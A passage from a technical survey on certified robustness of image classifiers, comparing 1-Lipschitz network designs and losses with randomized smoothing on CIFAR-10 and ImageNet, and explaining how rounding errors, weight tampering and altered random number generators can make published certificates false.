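‖PDv‖² ≤ Σᵢⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ |wᵢ||wⱼ| ≤ Σᵢ (Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ) wᵢ² = Σᵢ vᵢ² = 1

The second inequality uses 2|wᵢ||wⱼ| ≤ wᵢ² + wⱼ² and the symmetry of PᵀP.

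The entries of PᵀP measure how much the columns overlap. When P has two columns of length 1, D leaves them unchanged if they are perpendicular. If their inner product is 0.5, D multiplies both by 0.82, and the layer shrinks vectors in one direction to 58% of their length. Overlapping columns therefore reduce the range of the scores, so training moves the columns towards orthogonality without an explicit constraint. Convolutions have one scaling factor per input channel, which is computed from the kernel alone, whatever the image's size. After training, the layer is an ordinary convolution.

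The convex potential layer (CPL) of Meunier and colleagues has a different shape:

f(x) = x − (2/‖W‖²) × Wᵀσ(Wx + b)

Here σ is usually ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The layer takes a gradient descent step on a convex function, and if the step is short enough, it cannot move two points further apart. The same bound follows from the layer's derivative. ReLU switches each unit on or off, so near a given input the layer multiplies small changes by I − 2WᵀSW/‖W‖², where S is a diagonal matrix with ones for active units and zeros for the others. The matrix WᵀSW/‖W‖² is symmetric with eigenvalues between 0 and 1, so the full expression has eigenvalues between −1 and 1 and cannot enlarge a change. The layer needs two convolutions and an iterative estimate of ‖W‖.

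A single norm for the whole layer is cautious, because one large direction reduces the step for all units. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) introduces the SLL layer, which gives each unit its own factor with a formula similar to AOL's:

f(x) = x − 2W T⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b), where T is diagonal and Tᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |WᵀW|ᵢⱼ qⱼ/qᵢ

The positive numbers qᵢ are learned, and the layer does not need an iterative norm estimate.

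### Cost and accuracy compared

Published scores for these layers come from networks of different sizes, trained for different lengths of time. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) trained each layer except the more recent block reflectors in the same type of network, with the same loss, for 24 hours on one A100 graphics card. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results in percent for the network size with the best certified accuracy. The third column shows how the extra computation on the weights in each training step grows with the image side s, the number of channels c and the kernel side k.

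| Layer | Work on each image | Extra work on weights | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | about 5 convolutions in training, 12 in use | c²k² | 76.9 | 66.3 |
| CPL | 2 convolutions | s²c²k² | 76.8 | 65.2 |
| SLL | 2 convolutions | c³k⁴ | 75.3 | 62.8 |
| AOL | 1 convolution | c³k⁴ | 73.7 | 61.5 |
| Cayley | Fourier transforms and matrix products | s²c³ | 74.2 | 61.1 |

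The best and worst differ by only about five points. The top three all output their input plus a correction, as residual networks do, and Prach and colleagues think this is why they do better. Prach and colleagues found no sign of vanishing gradients in layers that can shrink their input, even though avoiding them was a main argument for exact orthogonality.

SOC took about three times as long to train as ordinary convolutions, while CPL was only slightly slower. On Imagenette, which has ten classes of larger photographs, CPL certified 82.4%, AOL 79.9%, SOC 78.4% and Cayley 75.8%. CPL therefore looks like the best of the five for large images.

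### Activations that keep the length

ReLU is 1-Lipschitz but discards information. For example, it turns the pair (−4, 3), which has length 5, into (0, 3), which has length 3. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot compensate for this with larger weights the way an ordinary network can.

Most 1-Lipschitz networks use the MaxMin activation, also called MinMax, which sorts the values in pairs. It turns (−4, 3) into (3, −4), so the length stays at 5, and gradients also keep their length. MaxMin is still nonlinear, because (−4, 3) and (3, −4) give the same output. *LipNeXt* uses an activation based on the absolute value, which also preserves both lengths. The two activations are nearly equivalent, because rotating a pair by 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of one coordinate and rotating back gives MaxMin. The orthogonal layers before and after the activation can perform these rotations.

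ReLU is less of a problem in residual layers such as CPL, which add the input back to the result. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Murari and colleagues that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Still, Prach and colleagues got better results when they added MaxMin between CPL layers.

*1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) proposes a more flexible replacement for MaxMin, but the thesis *Robust image classification with 1-Lipschitz networks* reports that removing MaxMin's theoretical shortcoming hardly improves robust classifiers in practice. The thesis instead identifies the amount of training data as a key factor. Brau and colleagues report that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

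### Why standard attention has no global bound

Transformers process an image as a list of tokens, each a set of numbers describing one patch. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all tokens. The weights depend on products between tokens, so a change in one token affects the result more when the other tokens have large values.

If all the layer's weight matrices are 1 and its input is three single-number tokens, 0, r and −r, the first token's output is 0. Moving that token from 0 to a small value h changes its output to approximately h × (1 + 2r²)/3. The layer magnifies the change by a factor of 1 if r = 1, 67 if r = 10 and 6,667 if r = 100, so no single constant bounds its sensitivity for all inputs.

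Replacing the products with squared distances gives a finite bound, but it worsens as the number of tokens grows. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Smoothing does not have this restriction, so Carlini and colleagues could use BEiT, a transformer, as their classifier.

### Training for margin

A 1-Lipschitz network with tiny margins has valid certificates that are useless. Ordinary cross-entropy loss, which rewards a high probability for the correct class, does not target any particular radius. Prach and Lampert use a modified version:

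loss = t × cross-entropy(softmax((s − u × y)/t), y)

Here s is the list of scores, and y has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Training subtracts the offset u from the correct class's score, so that score must exceed every other score by more than u to remain the highest. A radius of ε requires a margin of √2 × ε, so u = √2 corresponds to a radius of 1. The temperature t determines how quickly the reward for a larger margin fades once the margin exceeds u.

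Prach and Lampert varied both settings together for their smallest AOL network on CIFAR-10. The results, in percent, were as follows:

| Radius matching the offset | Temperature | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 1/64 | 79.8 | 45.3 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| 1/4 | 1/16 | 77.4 | 63.0 | 47.6 | 33.0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 55.0 | 47.9 | 22.2 |
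| 4 | 1 | 59.8 | 55.5 | 50.9 | 46.5 | 30.8 |
| 16 | 4 | 48.2 | 45.2 | 42.2 | 39.4 | 28.6 |

These differences are much larger than those between the layer types. Comparing two constructions is therefore misleading unless both use a loss tuned for the same radius. Setting the margin too high also hurts, as the last row has lower figures than the fourth in every column.

Other losses use the limited margin more selectively. GloRo, which Leino and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds an extra class whose score is the runner-up's plus √2 × L × ε. An image is certified at radius ε exactly when this class does not win, so ordinary classification training also trains for certification. Lai and colleagues' logit annealing loss reduces the reward for images whose margin is already large enough, which leaves more capacity for the others. Capacity is scarce, since 1-Lipschitz networks generally have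 more trouble fitting their training data than generalising from it, as *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* observes.

### Choosing the constant instead of the temperature

Dividing the scores by a temperature t has the same effect on the loss as allowing a Lipschitz constant of 1/t. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) therefore drop the temperature and adjust the Lipschitz constant L during training. They aim for calibration, meaning predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

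After each pass through the training data, the method finds the temperature T that would best calibrate the network on held-out images, and divides L by T. This lowers L when the network is overconfident (T above 1) and raises it when the network is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 35, varying by less than 3% across starting values from 0.01 to 10.

The table compares the result with networks trained at a fixed constant. All figures are in percent, and the calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

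| Constant in training | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | AutoAttack at 0.5 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1 | 55.9 | 47.5 | 23.0 |
| L = 4 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 51.8 | 13.5 |
| L = 16 | 85.5 | 47.2 | 46.1 | 3.2 |
| L = 32 | 86.7 | 30.8 | 41.9 | 1.6 |
| L = 128 | 88.6 | 0.8 | 32.8 | 5.5 |
| LiST, no offset | 86.6 | 34.5 | 43.3 | 0.8 |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.9 | 63.1 | 53.0 | 1.2 |

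With L = 1, the scores cannot differ enough to give any class a high probability, and the network underfits. With L = 128, certifying a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of about 26. Cross-entropy does little to push margins that high, because a margin of 10 already makes the correct class 22,000 times as probable as the runner-up. Almost no images are certified at that radius, yet a third withstand AutoAttack at a radius more than three times as large. The network is evidently much less sensitive than its bound allows, but the certificate is based on the worst case the bound permits.

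Calibration is a reasonable goal but a poor guide to robustness. Without an offset, LiST certifies 28 percentage points fewer of the images than a network with its Lipschitz constant fixed at 4. With an offset of 3, it roughly matches that network's accuracy and robustness and is far better calibrated. Chiron and colleagues report both 34.5% and 25.8% for what looks like the same set-up without an offset, so the result is uncertain. Someone who wants a particular certified radius still has to choose the offset by hand.

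## Training Lipschitz networks on ImageNet

Researchers developed most 1-Lipschitz layers on CIFAR-10, which has small images and ten classes, and had difficulty moving them to ImageNet. Hu, Zou and colleagues found that several orthogonal convolutions, including SOC and the Cayley transform, did not easily fit in memory with images of 224 by 224 pixels. The network also has to separate 1,000 classes instead of ten while its sensitivity to changes in the input is limited.

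Since 2023, four networks have raised deterministic certified accuracy on ImageNet. The table gives their results in percent at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. Some of the networks were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet (2023) | 86 million | none | 45.6 | 35.0 |
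| CHORD LiResNet (2023) | 83 million | 2 million | 49.0 | 38.3 |
| BRONet (2025) | 86 million | none | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 2 million | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 1 billion | none | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | none | 57.0 | 41.2 |

Papers disagree about the size of the two LiResNets, with figures ranging from 51 to 98 million parameters.

### LiResNet: residual blocks with a tight bound

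In an ordinary residual network, each block passes its input x through two or three layers with an activation between them, then adds the result, a correction g(x), to x. If g has a Lipschitz constant of K, the usual bound on the block's Lipschitz constant is 1 + K. The block reaches this bound only if the correction points in the same direction as the input, which is unlikely with thousands of dimensions.

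Suppose the correction that a residual block adds to its input is always perpendicular to the input and half as long. The block then stretches vectors by a factor of √1.25, or about 1.12, but its Lipschitz bound is 1.5. For 12 such blocks in a row, the true factor is at most about 3.8, while the product of the bounds is about 130.

Hu, Zou and colleagues avoided this by using a single convolution as the correction:

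r(x) = x + Conv(x)

LiResNet's residual block is linear, so it equals one convolution with slightly different weights, and a standard iterative method can estimate its spectral norm accurately. A MaxMin activation after each block makes the network nonlinear. Adding the block's input back to its output makes deep networks easier to train. On CIFAR-100, a plain convolutional network certified 36.5% of images with 6 blocks and 35.0% with 12, and it failed to train with 18. LiResNet certified 37.2% with 6 blocks and 38.0% with 18.

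LiResNet does not force its layers to be orthogonal, but uses GloRo training to keep the product of their norms small.

### A loss for a thousand classes

The usual GloRo loss increases the margin only between the correct class and the runner-up. With many classes, the runner-up changes often. Early in training on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, more than 30% of images had a different runner-up from one pass through the data to the next, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. Gains in the margin over one class could therefore be lost while training increased the margin over another.

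Hu, Zou and colleagues' EMMA loss (for "efficient margin maximization") handles all rivals at once:

loss = −log( exp(f_y) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ + εᵢKᵢ) )

Here f_y is the score of the correct class, fᵢ is the score of class i, and Kᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of f_y − fᵢ. εᵢ is the radius at which the network can currently certify the image against class i, limited to the range from 0 to a target ε.

The term εᵢKᵢ is the most that class i could gain on the correct class under a perturbation of size εᵢ. While the certified radius is below the target, adding this term brings class i level with the correct class, so training keeps pushing them apart. Beyond the target, the added amount stops growing with the margin, so training pushes them apart less and less. If class i is ahead of the correct class, εᵢ is zero, so the network learns to classify an image before it learns to certify it.

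Switching to EMMA raised LiResNet's certified accuracy from 28.8% to 30.3% on Tiny-ImageNet but only from 66.2% to 66.3% on CIFAR-10. This difference fits the explanation about changing rival classes.

Large numbers of classes remained difficult for Lipschitz networks. Hu, Zou and colleagues trained LiResNets for radius 1 on subsets of 100 to 1,000 ImageNet classes. Going from 100 classes to all 1,000 reduced the robust network's clean and certified accuracy by about 30% each, compared with a drop of about 10% in the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained network.

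### More capacity and generated images

LiResNet lacked the capacity to fully fit even the CIFAR-10 training set, and adding more of the same blocks soon stopped helping. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) added eight dense layers near the end of the network. In a dense layer every output depends on every input, which adds many parameters for little computation. They kept these layers orthogonal with a fast version of the Gram–Schmidt process, which makes vectors perpendicular. They called the result CHORD LiResNet.

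On CIFAR-10, the new layers raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 70.0% to 75.6%, and better use of generated images raised it to 78.1%. The same network reached 69.2% with real images alone and 75.4% with generated images alone. The best mixture had three generated images for each real one.

Hu, Leino and colleagues think the generated images help because they are easier to classify on average. A Lipschitz network uses much of its limited capacity on outliers and ambiguous images. Easier images leave it more capacity to move class boundaries away from typical images.

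Certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 35.0% to 38.3%, and nearly all of the gain seems to have come from the 2 million generated images. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) retrained CHORD LiResNet without those images and got 35.3%, so the extra layers alone added only about 0.3 points.

*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) suggests separating results with generated data from results without it. On ImageNet, this changes which network ranks higher. BRONet trained without generated images scores below CHORD LiResNet trained with them, but more than two points above it when neither network uses them.

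### What BRONet changed

Lai and colleagues started from CHORD LiResNet and made three changes. The table shows the results of adding these changes one at a time, then adding generated images. All figures are percentages on ImageNet.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHORD LiResNet, retrained | 47.3 | 35.3 | 25.1 | 16.9 |
| With logit annealing loss | 47.8 | 36.6 | 26.7 | 18.7 |
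| With fixed pooling as well | 48.8 | 37.1 | 26.8 | 18.8 |
| With block reflector layers as well | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| With 2 million generated images as well | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |

The logit annealing loss multiplies a cross-entropy loss by (1 − p)⁵, where p is the probability of the correct class after subtracting an offset from its score. The factor is 1/32 at p = 0.5 and 1/100,000 at p = 0.9, so images with a comfortable margin hardly influence training. The fixed pooling layer takes the ℓ2 norm of each patch and replaces a learned downsampling layer.

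The block reflector layers that BRONet is named after added only 0.5 points of certified accuracy at radius 36/255, while the loss added 1.3 and the generated images 3.1. The block reflectors added more at the two larger radii. They replaced only part of the network's main stack, which has six ordinary convolutions with regularized norms followed by eight block reflector layers.

### The LipNeXt block

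The largest networks so far are those of Hu, Hu and Fredrikson. LipNeXt cuts an image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers, one per channel. Each of its 32 blocks then computes

Z = σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b)

where M and R are orthogonal matrices. The steps are as follows:

1. Add a learned number p to all channels at each position, so that later steps can tell positions apart.
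2. Mix the channels at each position with R.
3. Apply the shift S, which moves one sixteenth of the channels up by one position, and the same share down, left and right. The other three quarters stay in place, and values that leave one edge return at the opposite one.
4. Undo the mixing with Rᵀ, mix the channels again with M, and add a constant b.
5. Take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leave the rest unchanged (σ).

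The block is 1-Lipschitz because adding a constant, multiplying by an orthogonal matrix and rearranging values all preserve distances between inputs, and the absolute value never increases them.

The matrix R determines which combinations of channels move. Without the shift, R and Rᵀ would cancel and no information would pass between positions. On CIFAR-10, shifting a quarter of the channels gave a certified accuracy of 73.2% at 36/255, compared with 53.6% for shifting none and 67.4% for shifting all of them.

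Shifts alone do not explain LipNeXt's results. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) had already built a Lipschitz network around shifts, and its model with 49 million parameters certified 28.1% of Tiny-ImageNet. A LipNeXt with 64 million parameters certified 32.0%. Neither model used generated images.

### Keeping the matrices orthogonal

LipNeXt updates each orthogonal matrix by multiplying it by exp(Δ), where Δ is skew-symmetric. To save time, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson truncate the power series for exp(Δ), keeping fewer terms when the Frobenius norm of Δ is smaller.

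| Size of Δ | Formula used |
|---|---|
| below 0.05 | I + Δ + Δ²/2 |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | the same plus Δ³/6 |
| 0.25 to 1 | the same plus Δ³/6 + Δ⁴/24 |
| 1 or more | the exact exponential |

The short formulas do not give exactly orthogonal matrices, and the errors of the shortest one accumulate because it always stretches vectors slightly. The stretch is at most about 0.00002% per update. Over the roughly 1,250 updates in one pass through ImageNet, the stretch could reach 0.02% for one matrix and about 2% for the whole network. The certified radii would then be about 2% too large.

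The correction at the end of each pass removes these errors. It decomposes each matrix X into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and the diagonal matrix Σ contains the factors by which X stretches different directions. It then replaces X with UVᵀ, which sets all of these factors to 1. The decomposition is slow, but running it once per pass is practical. Omitting the correction lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 72.3%.

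LipNeXt also adapts Lookahead, a method that steadies training by regularly moving the weights halfway back to an earlier state. The average of two orthogonal matrices may not be orthogonal (the average of I and −I is zero), so LipNeXt returns to the earlier matrix and applies half of the summed updates. Without this step, certified accuracy was 72.4%.

This design makes large networks practical to train. On a machine with eight H100 GPUs, one pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for the LipNeXt with 1 billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet, which has less than a tenth as many. LipNeXt consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which work well in fast 16-bit arithmetic. BRONet's Fourier transforms need more precision, and LiResNet's training sometimes overflowed in 16 bits.

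### What 2 billion parameters bought

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained a separate model for each of two radii, with a training target of up to 1.5 times that radius. The table gives the results in percent.

| Network | Trained for 36/255: clean | certified | Trained for 1: clean | certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LipNeXt, 1 billion | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
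| LipNeXt, 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

No single network has both 57.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1. Training the biggest model for the larger radius lowers its clean accuracy by 16 points.

At a radius of 36/255, the paper reports a 3% gain in certified accuracy over earlier work, which holds against BRONet trained without generated images. Against BRONet trained with them, LipNeXt leads by 0.5 points and has 23 times as many parameters. Its clean accuracy is 4.7 points higher. LipNeXt was trained on ImageNet without generated images. Adding them would probably improve its result, since they raised its certified accuracy at this radius on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

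The 8.2-point gain at radius 1 is larger, but the only comparison is with LiResNet, the oldest of the four networks, because neither CHORD LiResNet nor BRONet has a published ImageNet result at that radius. Clean accuracy rose by 22 points, so most of the additional correct predictions have no certificate at radius 1.

To measure the effect of size, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained 32-block LipNeXts of different widths for radius 1 on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes.

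| Channels | Approximate parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5 | 22.9 |
| 1,456 | 130 million | 43.5 | 24.5 |
| 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8 | 26.2 |
| 2,896 | 512 million | 48.5 | 28.2 |
| 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7 | 30.0 |

Each doubling of the parameters added between 1.6 and 2 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. Adding depth helped less. At 2,048 channels, going from 32 to 64 blocks added 0.7 points, and going to 128 added nothing. With the total fixed at 1 billion parameters, 32 blocks worked best.

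The number of classes affects certified accuracy more than doubling the network's size does. The network with 1 billion parameters reached 30.0% certified accuracy with 400 classes but 21.1% with all 1,000. On the full set, doubling the network to 2 billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 points at 36/255. At 1.3 points per doubling, the network would need about 25 more doublings to reach the 54.3% that Carlini and colleagues certified at radius 1 with smoothing.

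### Choosing between smoothing and a Lipschitz network

The table compares the largest LipNeXt trained for radius 1 with Carlini and colleagues' diffusion denoised smoothing at σ = 0.5, their best noise level for that radius.

| | Diffusion denoised smoothing | LipNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy at radius 1 | 54.3% | 22.4% |
| Clean accuracy | 77.1% | 41.0% |
| Forward passes per certificate | 10,000 through two networks | 1 |
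| Guarantee | up to 0.1% chance of error per certificate | deterministic |
| Parameters | 857 million in total | 2 billion |
| Training | none, uses two pretrained networks | from scratch, for one radius |

Smoothing is far more accurate than Lipschitz networks, even at small radii. Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of images at radius 0.5. Those images are also certified at the smaller radius of 36/255, where LipNeXt certifies 41.2%.

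Cohen and colleagues' 2019 ResNet-50 reached 37% certified accuracy at radius 1 without a diffusion model or extra data, so pretrained models are not the main reason for smoothing's lead. They do make smoothing easier to upgrade, whereas Lipschitz networks can benefit from them only indirectly, for example by training on generated images.

The gap between Lipschitz networks and smoothing is much smaller on CIFAR-10. Hu, Leino and colleagues reported 35.1% certified accuracy at radius 1, compared with 35.5% for Carlini and colleagues and 39.8% for the best smoothing method in their comparison. Likely reasons for the wider gap on ImageNet include its many classes and its larger images, which show the same object with more pixels and so make noise of a given strength easier to remove.

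Speed is the main advantage of Lipschitz networks. Hu, Zou and colleagues certified all 50,000 ImageNet test images with LiResNet in less than a minute, while diffusion denoised smoothing takes about eight minutes for one image. Brau and colleagues describe a single forward pass as the least computation known to provide a robustness guarantee.

But counting forward passes exaggerates the difference at small radii. With σ = 0.25, a certificate at radius 36/255 requires only about 86 of 100 noisy copies to receive the same label, so 100 copies are enough. Nearly all the images that a smoothed classifier certifies at radius 0.5 would pass this test. Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-50 certifies 49% of images at that radius, and the test would take it 0.15 seconds per image.

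A single pass through the largest LipNeXt also takes a lot of computation. If it divides an image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, as LiResNet does, it applies 2 billion weights at 256 positions, which takes about 500 billion multiplications. A ResNet-50 needs about 4 billion, so running it on 100 noisy copies takes slightly less computation than one pass through LipNeXt, and it certifies more images. LiResNet and BRONet are much smaller and do have a speed advantage over smoothing.

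The deterministic guarantee matters less than its supporters suggest. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson regard even a 0.1% error rate in randomized smoothing as unacceptable for security-critical uses. But the number of samples needed to lower that rate grows with the logarithm of the inverse error rate, not exponentially, as Hu, Zou and colleagues write. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 noisy copies of an image reduces the permitted error from one in a thousand to one in a million, with the same maximum certified radius.

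For now, smoothing is the better choice for radii of 0.5 or more if minutes of computation per image are acceptable. A small Lipschitz network is suitable for certifying thousands of images per second at a radius of about 0.14 if a clean accuracy of around 50% is acceptable.

Training a Lipschitz network on a much larger set of images would be a test that favours the approach. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson leave training on large sets of captioned images to future work. If certified accuracy at radius 1 rose well above 22%, a shortage of data would be part of the problem, but if it hardly changed, the limit on sensitivity would be the more likely obstacle. For smoothing, the most useful evidence would be certified accuracy on ImageNet with 100 or 1,000 noisy copies and a fast denoiser, compared with a Lipschitz network using the same amount of computation. The two methods also can't be compared directly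 at radius 0.5, because none of the four Lipschitz papers reports an ImageNet result at that radius.

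## Checking whether a reported certificate holds

A published certified accuracy can be wrong even when the theorem behind it is right. Computers round numbers that the proof treats as exact, the noise may not be properly random, and some methods use an estimate where the proof requires a bound. The figure may also come from too few test images, or from an average that hides failures. A reader can check for most of these problems in the paper or its code.

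### Rounding errors in smoothing

The proofs for smoothing and Lipschitz networks both assume exact real arithmetic, but computers usually work with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits, and round after every operation.

In smoothing, rounding can leave a trace of the original image in a noisy copy. When a program adds noise to a pixel value, it rounds the sum, and some results are possible for one original value but not for another. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a classifier for single numbers that looks for this trace:

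F(x) = 1 if (x − a) + a = x, and 0 otherwise, with a = 210/255

The equation always holds in exact arithmetic, but on a computer it holds for almost all noisy copies of a and only 46% of noisy copies of 0. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 votes, the usual procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around a, although 0 is only 0.82 away and gets the other label.

The smoothing theorem relies on the overlap between the distributions of noisy copies of two nearby images. After rounding, these distributions may barely overlap, because each of the thousands of pixel values can reveal a little about the original image. Voráček and Hein used this to construct a classifier with a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, which they sorted into two classes, even though every one of those images has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company that knew the test images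 could use this classifier for them and an ordinary one for all other images.

The repair rounds every noisy pixel value to a whole grey level before the base classifier receives it. Voráček and Hein draw these levels from a table of exact probabilities, so no rounding error enters the noise. With the repair, certifying an ImageNet image takes 8.67 seconds instead of 8.65 if all images share the same noise, and 129 seconds if each image gets fresh noise. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Without the repair, a certificate for an honestly trained network is probably still right, but it is not strictly proved.

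Rounding can also make the calculated radius too large. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) moved an image towards the class boundary by almost exactly its certified radius, then tried many neighbouring floating-point numbers. They found adversarial examples inside the certified radius for more than half of the inputs to random linear classifiers and up to 15% of the inputs to a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. These rates come from measuring the perturbation's size in ordinary rounded arithmetic. The attack still succeeded, but less often, when they used a strict upper bound on the true size.

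Most of these adversarial examples lie so close to the edge of the certified region that they hardly matter in practice. But subtracting a small constant from every radius doesn't reliably fix the problem, because the error grows with the number of inputs and operations. Jin and colleagues still found adversarial examples within some radii after subtracting 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which stores a lower and an upper limit for every number, so the program can report the lower limit of the radius.

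### Rounding errors in Lipschitz networks

Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier for Lipschitz networks that calculates in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness, but the proof assumes that the network also calculates exactly. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that this certifier issued false certificates for all three image classifiers that Tobler and colleagues had used.

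The false certificates for the original networks were harmless. Their radii were between 0.00000004 and 0.000002, and a search of ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates at the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3.

An attacker who controls the network's weights can do much more. Murray added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and changed the output layer to subtract the effect. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the rounding errors in the huge values outweigh the small differences that decide the class. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 98.3%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. Murray found adversarial examples within that radius for 24 of those images. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network led to at least 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued.

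Murray's solution is a stricter condition for issuing a certificate:

margin > largest loss of margin under a perturbation + E

E is an upper bound on the effect of rounding at the image and at every other image within the radius. A less cautious version runs the network once in 64-bit arithmetic and uses the measurements to reduce E. The new certifier rejects all the false certificates that Murray found and takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop. The table gives its certified accuracy in percent for networks that run in 32-bit arithmetic.

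| Data set | Radius | Ignoring the network's rounding | With the worst-case E | With the measured E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.3 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0 | 17.0 | 27.5 |

The loss is largest on CIFAR-10 because its images have a large ℓ2 norm compared with the radius. This ratio is about 207 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for a set of handwritten characters, where a network of the same design lost only about one point. Murray did not test ImageNet networks, but a mid-grey ImageNet image has a norm of about 194, so the ratio at radius 36/255 is about 1,400. Requiring certificates to hold despite rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic could therefore greatly reduce certified accuracy on ImageNet.

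In 64-bit arithmetic, Murray's method certified exactly as many images as the certifier that ignores rounding, but in 16-bit arithmetic it certified none. A paper on a Lipschitz network should therefore state the arithmetic precision used in its evaluation. This matters for LipNeXt, which is designed to take advantage of fast 16-bit arithmetic. A certificate for a network running in 64-bit arithmetic also doesn't cover the same network running in 16-bit arithmetic, because its outputs can differ.

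The bound on the network's sensitivity is another number to check. Programs approximate the spectral norm of each layer step by step. Power iteration, a standard method, approaches the norm from below, so stopping too early makes the certified radius too large. Gram iteration approaches it from above. It starts with the weight matrix A₀ = M and repeatedly computes

Aₖ = Aₖ₋₁ᵀAₖ₋₁

After n steps, the spectral norm of M is at most the Frobenius norm of Aₙ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) raised to the power 1/2ⁿ. For a 512 by 512 orthogonal matrix, whose spectral norm is 1, this bound falls from 22.6 at the start to 1.0008 after 12 steps. Tobler and colleagues needed tens of hours to compute the bound in exact fractions for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network. Murray's version uses 64-bit numbers, adds a bound on their rounding errors, and takes 19.5 seconds for the whole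 network.

### Tampered random numbers

Programs usually generate the noise for smoothing with a pseudorandom number generator, a formula whose output looks random. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) altered the default generator of NumPy, a widely used library. One of its attacks changes the bit that sets the sign of a noise value, and in its strongest form makes all the noise positive.

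They certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with this generator. Among the images that kept their label, the radius grew by at least 50% for 28%, and the largest increase was 81-fold. That image's original radius must have been below 0.01, since 10,000 votes at σ = 0.25 cannot certify a radius above 0.80. The more common increases of 50% or 100% are more worrying, because they can make a modest radius look useful.

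The tampering is hard to notice. The attacked classifier's accuracy was close to normal, and short samples of its random bits mostly passed the randomness tests published by NIST, the US standards agency. Three of the NIST tests detected every altered generator in samples of a million bits, but they missed the two most subtly altered generators in most samples of up to 100,000 bits. The Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether numbers follow a normal distribution, missed one altered generator that more than doubled the radius of 4% of images.

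This attack requires control of the software or hardware, so it concerns companies that buy certification as a service more than readers of research papers. The simplest check is to repeat the certification with a different random number generator and compare the vote counts, which should differ only by chance.

Dahiya and colleagues also suggest that a cloud service could remove a customer's noise with a diffusion model and add its own. That alone would not invalidate the certificate, because the smoothing theorem allows the base classifier to clean an image or add noise to it. But the theorem requires the base classifier to treat every query the same way, regardless of earlier queries, so a service that recognised certification queries and answered them differently would break the guarantee.

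### What an error rate of 0.001 means over a test set

The usual error rate of 0.001 limits the chance of a false certificate for each image separately. The table shows how these chances can add up over a test set if noise is drawn independently for each image.

| Test images | Expected number of false certificates | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | up to 0.5 | up to 39% |
| 1,000 | up to 1 | up to 63% |
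| 50,000 | up to 50 | up to almost 100% |

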